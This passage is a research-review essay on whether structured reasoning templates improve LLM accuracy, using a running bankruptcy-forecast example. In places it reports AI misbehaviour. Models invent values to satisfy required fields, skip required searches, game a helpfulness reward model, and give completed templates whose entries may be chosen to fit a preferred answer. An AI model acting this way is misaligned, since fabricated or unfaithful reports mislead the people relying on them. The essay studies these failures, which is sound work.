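When $\sigma = 0.02$ and $T/M = 1$, accuracy is 24% with two steps, peaks at 30% with six, and falls back to 24% with twenty. A model twice as capable peaks at 54% with three steps.

In experiments, too, accuracy peaks and then falls as solutions get longer. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard competition maths problems. The best length was 14 steps for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. The largest model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than its solutions of the best length. Harder problems needed more steps. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a similar peak across ten other tasks that require logic or exact tracking.

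Comparisons of long and short answers can exaggerate the harm from longer reasoning, because models write more when a question is hard. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) makes this point about the length of wrong answers. Comparing answers to the same question avoids the problem. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) did this on maths benchmarks and still found that the shortest answer was more accurate than a random one, by 2 to 16 points on average. Even then, the extra length may be a result of errors rather than their cause, since a model that goes wrong tends to keep writing.

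To test whether length affects accuracy, researchers have to vary the length themselves. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on problems where large models had done worse than small ones. Telling the models to be brief raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. Some of that gain is probably an artefact, because problems chosen for a model's poor results will include some where it was unlucky. Asking for only the answer lowered accuracy for both large and small models, so some reasoning was useful.

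Guo and colleagues got a smaller effect when they told models how many swaps a puzzle needed. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the harder puzzles but stayed far below what a program could achieve, so excessive length was only a small part of the problem there.

These studies count steps that models wrote for themselves, which are usually smaller than the fields of a template. But the trade-off should apply to both, and a template has the same number of fields for every question and model. A template that suits a small model and a hard question could make a stronger model split up work it would do better in one step.

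### Which errors a later step can undo

Errors spread least when something outside the model can show that a step is wrong. When Guo and colleagues let models use a program that solves the swapping puzzles exactly, accuracy on the harder puzzles rose from 17–42% to 76–94%. The remaining failures came from formatting and copying mistakes as the model and the program exchanged information.

Having a model recheck its own work is a weaker safeguard. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total before each addition. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled barely improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

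A later step can also repair an earlier one if the procedure lets the model go back. Without checks on individual steps, a chain of ten steps that are each 95% reliable succeeds 60% of the time. A final review that finds and fixes half of the errors raises this to 78%. The reviewer needs the original evidence to do this, but a pipeline often passes on only conclusions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found greater faithfulness with separate calls, which also means that an error in one call was more likely to reach the answer.

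In the Halden template, the analyst can check the loan date and the cash balance against the company's filings, and she should do that before any later field uses them. She can't check the 40% chance of bankruptcy after a failed refinancing. If the third field shows that Halden has just missed an interest payment, the base rate in the first field describes the wrong group of companies. A template that runs in one direction would keep that base rate, so she could add an instruction to choose the comparison group again once all the evidence is in and recalculate everything that depends on it.

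## Do required steps lead a model to invent content?

Suppose the Halden template has a required field called "historical frequency", for the share of comparable retail chains that go bankrupt within a year. If the model's training or a search supplies a good figure, the field adds useful information to the forecast. Otherwise, the model still has to fill in the field, and the most natural entry is a plausible percentage.

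An invented figure can change the forecast substantially. Suppose the model puts the initial probability of bankruptcy at 4% when the true figure is 12%, and later evidence triples the odds. The odds formula then gives 11% instead of 29%. An analyst who reads the completed form can't tell that the first number was a guess.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* makes a model's replies follow a schema, a list of fields and the values each may hold. This guarantees that no required field is missing, but not that the values are true. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose output fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong, though some of those errors were probably misreadings rather than inventions.

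Some prompts even tell models to fill in missing values. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract information from images, instructs them to handle a missing required value by writing "#" in a text field or picking the first option if the schema gives a list. The "#" is clearly a placeholder, but the first option looks like a real answer.

### The same question in three formats

The most direct test of required fields comes from Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, who asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models saw that the post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what any reply said, so any description of the replies was an invention. They answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a sentiment from a fixed list, several themes and a typical quotation. The table shows how often they invented a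 reaction, in per cent:

| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

With required fields, a model could only invent an answer or break the format. Haiku broke the format every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. That response is truthful, but a program that expects JSON would fail on it. The last column therefore mainly shows which models invented answers to keep to the format.

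The required fields clearly caused GPT-5.5 to invent content. They explain much less of the invention in Sonnet and most of the open models, which described the missing replies almost as often when they answered in prose. Haiku invented less with required fields than without them.

Usman also used support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials with required fields, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. The Claude models, even Sonnet, invented nothing in any format, so a model's behaviour with one form may not predict its behaviour with another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly.

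A field that accepts only a number also gives the model no way to answer "not known", though Usman didn't test one. A general warning in the prompt may not help. When Usman told models not to infer sentiment, four of the six tested still invented it in the required fields, although there were only ten trials per model. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) also found that some models largely followed the descriptions inside a schema when these conflicted with the prompt. It's therefore safer if the field itself permits "not known".

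The questions on these forms were about a document that plainly lacked the answer, whereas a reasoning template requires information a model may partly remember, such as how often retailers fail. There seem to be no published tests of how often models invent base rates or precedents to complete a template, so that risk is inferred from tests like Usman's.

### Allowing "not known" and requiring a source

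The Halden field could take any of these forms:

| Historical frequency field | What the model can write without a figure | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage | Only a guess | That it lies between 0 and 100 |
| A percentage or "not known" | "Not known", or a guess | The same |
| A percentage with a source and an exact quotation, or "not known" | "Not known", or a guess with an invented source | That the source exists and contains the quotation |

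A "not known" option is easy to add, but it works only if the model uses it. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 always used the option and Opus nearly always did, while the open models mostly ignored it. Usman then ran five open models with software that enforced the form but allowed "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, the models never gave that answer for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) similarly found that telling models when to abstain helped the more powerful ones more than the smaller ones.

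People who extract data from medical texts already use such fields. A prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) offers "yes", "no" and "not documented", and tells the model not to write "no" just because a doctor's note doesn't mention something. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a stricter system for reports on a type of cancer. If the model gives any answer other than "unknown", it must also quote a passage, and a program rejects the answer if the passage doesn't appear in the text. If all three attempts fail, the system records a failure separately from "unknown".

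Neither design comes with a measurement of how much invented content it prevents. A genuine quotation can also fail to support the answer. For example, the model could quote a figure from a real report on restaurant closures and present it as the bankruptcy rate for shops.

Training a model to reason may make it less likely to say that it doesn't know. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asked how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than their counterparts without it. These two models often made up the missing details and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models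 have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on them.

Both models that did worse in AbstentionBench had learned to reason by imitating examples. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training by imitation alone or reinforcement learning alone tends to increase hallucination, while combining them can reduce it. So the 24% figure may not apply to current leading models.

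### How one false statement leads to others

An invented base rate stays in the context, and the model may then add text that fits it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed this effect in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which nearly always began their answers to yes-or-no questions with "Yes" or "No" and then justified them. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason (the product is 9685). But when the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. In such separate checks, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false justifications and ChatGPT identified 67%.

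Reasoning before answering prevented most of the errors, which supports putting the probability last in a template. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a false step of this kind about 95% of the time. An early field can therefore commit the model to a mistake even if the answer comes last.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often false claims follow true and false ones in long factual answers. After a true claim, the next claim was false 74% of the time for the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 29% of the time for one with 8 billion parameters. After a false claim, these rates rose to roughly 80% and 50%, or 1.08 and 1.71 times as high. Despite the paper's title, the larger model made fewer errors in both cases, but its error rate rose more after a false claim. False claims may cluster partly because some parts of a topic are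 harder, although Chakrabarti found the same pattern when looking only at answers that mixed true and false claims.

Reasoning models often recover from a false statement in their own reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models partway through a problem, inserted a false mathematical fact and let them continue. Most of the models still reached the right answer on nearly every problem, often after writing something like "Wait, that's not right". False facts did more harm when they came early. But the researchers used only problems that all the models could solve, and a false fact in mathematics soon conflicts with something else, whereas nothing in the Halden template would conflict with a false 4%.

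Accuracy dropped more consistently when the researchers rewrote the models' reasoning in a tidier style, without changing its content, than after a false fact. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. A template might have a similar effect, because its fields are meant for finished statements, but von Recum and colleagues didn't test one.

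Models seem to recover less well when the false statement is part of the question, as it would be for a later call in a pipeline. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and programming questions with either a true or a false piece of background. Average accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false background, and GPT-5.2's fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Depending on the model, 2% to 39% of responses explicitly corrected the false statement. Some of the gap may exist because the true background helped.

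### Separate checks and searches

Since models can often recognise their own false claims in a new conversation, one remedy is to check each claim separately. In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers them without access to the draft, and then revises the draft. They reported that this reduced hallucination. The recognition rates from Zhang and colleagues help explain why, but they come only from false claims, so they don't measure how often a model would reject true ones.

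Checks work better before a false fact has become part of a conclusion. The claim "4% of retail chains fail each year" is easier to check than a final paragraph that calls Halden's risk modest. In the four-stage pipeline in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o's ability to detect false facts fell by 21 percentage points from the first stage to the last. Running the same checks after every stage, instead of only at the end, lowered the share of surviving false facts by 42 points.

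Searching at each step can keep a model from inventing content. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a question that required it to work out who performed *Never Too Loud*, which city that band started in, and what castle stands there. Without tools, the model guessed the city was London and answered "Tower of London". With five searches, it found that the band was Danko Jones, from Toronto, and that the castle was Casa Loma. On a set of questions like this, removing the search tool lowered accuracy from 14% to 4%. But searching sometimes introduced errors. In one case, the model remembered an identifier correctly, then replaced it with a wrong one from a search and used that in a calculation.

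### When reasoning takes the place of a search

A model that reasons may also skip a search it needs. Żywot and colleagues used one model to plan the work and others to search, run code or read files. When the planning model reasoned first, average tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1. This was often an improvement. On graduate-level science questions, total calls fell from 72 to 5 and accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%.

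In some cases, though, the planning model worked out an answer in its reasoning without using the tool the question required. In others, it treated a source as unavailable without trying to open it, or wrote a search query that favoured the answer it already expected. Żywot and colleagues describe these failures but don't count them, and they tested only Qwen3 models.

Requiring a base rate doesn't prevent the model from inventing content, because it can reason its way to a figure and fill in the source from memory. The analyst could instead require a search before the model completes the field, and check the tool-call log to see whether the search happened.

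### Why reasoning can make inventions harder to detect

Automatic methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the chosen answer, low self-rated confidence, or different answers on repeated runs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning can weaken these signs. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU exam from 81% to 92%, but the chance that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one fell from 80% to 76%.

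Reasoning made detection worse in 440 (57%) of 768 combinations of models, prompts, datasets and detection methods. That is only a moderate tendency, since about half would get worse by chance if reasoning had no effect. Most of the models were also small.

Methods that relied on the model's own assessment got worse by the most. One model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film and rated its certainty at 0.2. When the prompt told it to work through simpler sub-questions first, it referred to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", again gave a wrong answer and rated its certainty at 1.0. A confidence field in a template could mislead an analyst in the same way.

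Comparing repeated runs remained more effective, because the model still occasionally named the right film. The analyst could run the whole Halden template several times and distrust the historical frequency if it varies from 3% to 12%. She should start each run from the beginning, because Chakrabarti found that one widely used answer-comparison method gave weaker warnings for false claims that followed other false claims.

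### Splitting a text into claims to check it

Many fact-checking systems split a text into short claims and check each one. The splitting can be fairly accurate. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers about animal health, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning, and none involved invented content.

It is less clear whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that some studies found improvements and others found losses. If a sentence passes only when all its parts do, wrong rejections add up, as errors do in any chain of steps. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, with almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy and mixed results for specialised checkers.

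Splitting a claim into parts can help if each part comes with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised the F1 score by 0.06 on one dataset when the evidence matched each part. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. On another dataset, adding parts without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.07. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model to side issues.

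*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026) measures the benefit of splitting a query into parts separately from the benefit of checking it more times. A model checked 305 database queries, 243 of which contained errors. It caught 61 of the faulty queries when it checked each whole query once, 83 when it checked the whole query repeatedly, and 97 when it made the same number of checks on separate parts. False alarms rose only from 6 to 8. But splitting made another checking method less accurate, so the benefit depends on the method.

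The sub-questions can also introduce unverified assumptions, a problem that *If We May De-Presuppose* tries to solve. For example, "When did Halden miss its interest payment?" assumes that Halden missed one. A template that asks for three precedents also assumes that three exist, so asking for "up to three precedents, or none" would be better.

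## Does a template still help a model trained to reason?

A reasoning model may write several pages of thought before it fills in the first field of the Halden template. It may already have looked for a base rate, compared the March loan with Halden's cash and settled on a probability. In that case, the template can help mainly by changing that earlier reasoning. If the bitter lesson holds here, training has already found better steps than the template's.

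### How training produces steps that nobody wrote

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero without starting from worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its answer between another. The prompt specified the order of the two parts but not their content.

The model made 16 attempts at each maths, coding or logic question. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The training method then compared the reward of each attempt, $r_i$, with the rewards of all 16:

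$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes the text of an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of them gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right, the model learns nothing from the question. (These figures leave out a second reward, for using the tags correctly.)

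A useless habit can spread this way if it happens to appear in right answers. But over thousands of questions, habits that help should spread faster.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose to five to seven times the starting level, though its answers also became much longer. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000. The researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, which may explain part of the surge.

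These steps built on R1-Zero's earlier training on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek researchers think this earlier training allowed the model to produce plausible attempts for the later training to select from.

### What human examples and readable language cost

Developers usually train a model to imitate good solutions before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek researchers skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They also point out that human solutions often omit reflection and checking. A textbook proof, for example, rarely includes the author's failed attempts.

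R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, the researchers began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, more human style. The table shows percentage scores at three points:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the human-style examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese maths olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
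| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |

The version of R1 in the middle column had only imitated examples, while R1-Zero had finished its reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't prove that human-style steps do harm. The researchers attribute that version's lower scores to the small number of examples. The final R1 caught up with R1-Zero on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. By then it had also trained on writing and other general tasks, so the remaining gap may not come from its reasoning style.

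The effect of requiring a consistent language is easier to isolate. During R1's training, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a separate test on a model with 7 billion parameters, language mixing got steadily worse without this reward. When the reward was added, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. The reward therefore made the reasoning more readable with little loss in performance, but it did not prescribe the steps.

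DeepSeek prescribed some steps for questions whose answers a program can't check. When the researchers generated example reasoning for general requests, they told the model to start by working out who the user was, what situation they were in and what they needed, including needs they hadn't stated. *DeepSeek-R1* reports this made the model better at interpreting requests but gives no figures.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable on such requests because another model had to score the answers. When the researchers trained for too long against a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Reasoning models have therefore been trained most reliably on problems with checkable answers, and a template may help more on other tasks.

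### Asking for steps the model already takes

Asking a reasoning model to reason now achieves little on questions with clear answers. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 25 times per prompt.

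| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3% |

The small effects on reasoning models make sense, because these models can think before they reply even when prompted for a direct answer. Asking them to reason still made them take 20% to 80% longer. Many of the ordinary models also reasoned by default when given no instructions on how to answer, so telling them to reason added less than the table suggests.

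The instruction sometimes made answers less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in all 25 runs fell by 13.1%. It fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model, a drop that Meincke and colleagues attribute to new errors on easy questions.

Some developers' advice has changed accordingly. DeepSeek recommends that users of R1 describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without worked examples, because examples consistently made the model's answers worse. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter that summarises recent guidance, lists "think step by step" among the techniques that no longer work on reasoning models. It recommends adjusting the model's effort setting and choosing carefully what to include in the context. But its main evidence that "think step by step" no longer works is the test by Meincke and colleagues, which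 used models that are now well over a year old.

A detailed template can still help by directing the model to a particular fact it might not have looked for, such as the bankruptcy rate of retailers that have missed an interest payment. "Think step by step" only prompts reasoning that the model would do anyway. In the forecasting tests, GPT-5.4 gained from a template that made it compute a starting probability from current data.

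### Guidance for problems without a clear answer

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning models still leave out useful steps. The researchers collected 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models, along with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, and labelled them using 28 elements from cognitive science, such as setting goals, checking a step and working backwards from the answer.

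One typical problem was what to do about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages but is attentive in person. On problems like this, which call for a diagnosis and a remedy, 45% of the models' reasoning began by working straight towards a solution. Successful reasoning more often began by identifying the relevant facts.

Models also checked their work much less on problems with no fixed procedure than on well-structured ones, while people checked about equally on both. Li and colleagues connect this to training on checkable answers. A model can't check a decision about how to treat a friend by recomputing it, as it can with a sum.

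The researchers then turned the patterns of successful reasoning into templates, one for each of 11 problem types. A program listed the elements and their order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the list as instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions told the model to identify the conflicting values, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each.

People supplied the vocabulary for these templates, but the order of the steps came from successful reasoning by models. The successful patterns of people and models were similar, sharing five of their seven elements, but the method still differs from writing down how an expert says she forecasts.

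Fifteen open models each answered 50 problems of every type. Each model had previously got half of them right and half wrong, so the test could detect harm as well as improvement. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the models grouped by how well they did without guidance:

| Models | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
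| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | −7.2 |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 | −6.0 |
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 | −4.0 |

The strongest models gained most on dilemmas but only 2.0 points on design problems, which also count as ill-structured. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 9.5 and 13.1 points overall. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan is demanding in itself, and that small models can't do it while also solving the problem.

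Guidance helped more as models became more capable, the opposite of what the bitter lesson would predict. But the strongest models tested were Qwen3 and others with at most 70 billion parameters, far behind today's leading models. The gains might keep growing with capability, or they might disappear once models learn during training to frame a problem before solving it.

The scores are also open to some doubt because GPT-4.1 graded every response against a reference answer, and a dilemma rarely has just one good answer. A response that names the competing values and goes through several options may look better to a grader even if its conclusion is no wiser. The main results compare guidance with no guidance, so some of the benefit could also come from extra reasoning rather than from these particular steps.

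Forecasting was not one of the 11 types. For Halden, the closest lesson may be to start with a field for the most important facts, such as the loan and the missed interest payment, and only then choose a comparison group for the base rate.

### Separating the steps from the form

A template with good steps can still lower accuracy because of its format. The drop could come from asking the model for a format such as JSON, or from constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format.

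*The Format Tax* separately tested asking for a format and enforcing it with constrained decoding on open models, and found that the request causes most of the loss in accuracy. At least one of the two significantly changed accuracy in 39 comparisons, and the request alone did so in 36 of these. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% but left accuracy almost unchanged, at about four to six points below that of free-form answers.

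Most of the loss from requiring a format disappears when a model reasons first. When it had to use a format, Qwen3-32B lost six or seven points on science, maths and logic puzzles with thinking turned off, but at most one point with thinking on. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the models' thinking dealt with the format, so the models seem to have solved the problem first and applied the format afterwards.

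Thinking didn't reduce the drop in writing quality when Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Quality fell by 6.8 points without thinking and by 8.4 points with it. Removing the LaTeX commands before grading barely changed the scores, so the text itself was worse.

A form sometimes improved reasoning. With thinking off and the format not enforced, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4 to 13 points higher on logic puzzles in most formats than when they answered freely. Each form had a field for reasoning followed by one for the answer. Most of the mistakes the forms prevented were real errors of deduction, such as naming the wrong person.

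Other models gained because the form stopped a bad habit. Nemotron 3 Nano often began a free answer by filling in a table of the solution before it had worked through the clues. A JSON field for reasoning made it go through the clues in order. Olmo 3.1 32B guessed in 16% of its free answers, and most of its gain from the forms disappeared when those guesses were excluded from the comparison.

Fan found a similar split with Claude Haiku 4.5. A JSON form with several fields raised its score on law questions by 15 points, perhaps because it led the model to consider each option in turn. The same form lowered its score by 13 points on physics, where each step has to follow from the one before.

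### Leaving room to reason before the fields

The largest losses occur when a form leaves no room for reasoning at all. Software often asks a model to return its answer through a function call, which means filling in values that another program will use. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini the same 100 hard maths problems in several ways:

| How the model had to answer | % correct |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 60 |
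| Reasoning in one turn, function call in the next | 59 |
| Function call allowed but not required | 57 |
| Free reasoning, then JSON in the same reply | 55 |
| Any valid JSON | 51 |
| Long JSON form with prescribed steps | 34 |
| Function call required immediately | 10 |

When the model had to call a function, it wrote only the values for the function, with no reasoning before them. It used about 330 tokens, compared with 750 for free reasoning. When the call was optional, it made one on only eight of the 100 problems. GPT-4o learned to write out its reasoning and then call the function, and did so on most problems with no loss of accuracy.

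The order of the fields matters for the same reason. GPT-4o got 56% right with free reasoning and 17% with a JSON form that had only an answer field. Adding one field for reasoning raised accuracy to 59%, but adding more fields lowered it, to 42% with the longest form. For an ordinary model, the Halden template should therefore be short, put the evidence first and end with the probability.

Field order should matter less for a reasoning model, and Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 offers some indirect support. Using JSON lowered the model's score on competition maths by 5.3 points without extended thinking and 2.3 points with it, although the difference could be due to chance. Turning thinking off to save time or money brings the problem back.

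Fan concludes that forms reduce a model's accuracy when it has little capacity to spare, which fits the large losses of Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, also did poorly with the longest form in later tests. It scored 93% at first, and then only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition. Its scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Fan suspects that the company changed how it ran the model. An analyst who relied on the first test alone would have missed the drop.

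### A template inside a long prompt

Templates can also stop working when people add other instructions around them. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* is by Heejin Jo, who develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Its prompt contained the STAR template, which asks for the situation, task, action and result. Jo had tested the template with a simple question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

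In an earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly without help, but did so 85% of the time with STAR in a ten-line prompt. Stating the task made the model's reasoning include the need to get the car to the car wash. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials and then in 100 more.

Jo then asked Sonnet 4.6 the same question using InterviewMate's full prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines over months of development. The prompt still included the STAR steps, but the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

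Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began with the wrong answer ("Short answer: Walk.") and only then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. The long prompt also gave the model a different role and many more rules, and Jo didn't test that prompt with only the answer-first instructions removed. The difference between the two profiles suggests that the order of the answer was not the only influence. Jo also cites a 2025 study of 20 leading models in which even the best followed only 68% of the instructions when given 500 at once. So a long prompt might weaken a template even if no instruction contradicts it.

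The experiment used only one question and ran with Claude's extended thinking turned off. A model that reasoned first might have identified the problem with walking before it wrote "Short answer".

Suppose the analyst adds the Halden template to her bank's standard prompt, which requires every report to open with its conclusion. An ordinary model would have to state the probability before it filled in the base rate. She could remove that rule, keep the probability as the last field, and have a program move it to the top of the finished report. She would also need to test the template inside the full prompt, and retest it whenever a colleague adds a rule.

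## Does a completed template show what determined the answer?

A completed Halden template looks like an explanation of the probability in its last field. The argument that templates leave a checkable record holds only if the other fields produced that probability. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't.

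### Formula or prose at the last step

With mechanical aggregation, the fields do determine the answer, because a formula computes it from them. But the model may have chosen the entries to suit an answer it already favoured. Suppose the prompt mentions that the analyst's colleagues expect Halden to fail, and this inclines the model towards 25% before it fills in anything. With the earlier figures (a 30% chance of a failed refinancing, then a 40% chance of bankruptcy if it fails and 2% if it succeeds), the formula gives 13.4%. The model could instead enter 50%, 48% and 2%:

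$$0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.25$$

None of these entries looks absurd, the arithmetic is correct, and the colleagues' opinion appears nowhere on the form. Even one uncertain field allows very different forecasts. If the other two entries stay at 40% and 2%, raising the refinancing risk from 8% to 61% raises the forecast from 5% to 25%.

This can happen without the model calculating backwards, because an early leaning could make higher figures more likely in every field. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning. Putting the probability last in the template wouldn't prevent that. The formula still has some value, because the model can reach 25% only by giving figures that the analyst can question.

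With narrative aggregation, the answer may not depend on the fields at all. The model could enter 30%, 40% and 2%, discuss them in a paragraph and conclude that the risk is 6%. The analyst can detect the mismatch by calculating that the entries imply 13.4%, but she still won't know where the 6% came from. The model may have considered a possible buyer for the company, which the template had no field for. If the model had written 13%, that wouldn't be much evidence that it used the entries, since it could have chosen them to match.

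She would learn more by changing the refinancing risk to 60% and asking for the final answer again. The formula would then give about 25%. If the model still writes 6%, that field had little influence on the answer.

### What people can report about their own reasons

People also give reasons that did not influence them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

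In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said that the three features had made them like him less, when their dislike of him had actually lowered their ratings of the features. If they had filled in a form with a field for each feature and then an overall rating, it would have looked consistent, even though their overall opinion had influenced the earlier fields.

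Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their judgments with general theories about what usually influences such judgments. In support, they describe an experiment in which women read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview, and asked the readers how each fact had affected their ratings. The reported effects had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones for ratings of intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. Other people, who got only a summary of the facts, guessed the effects about as well as the readers reported them. So even an accurate report may not come from special knowledge of one's own reasoning.

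These studies probably understate people's self-knowledge, since Nisbett and Wilson chose most of the situations expecting people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge in ordinary choices. Their participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. The participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices.

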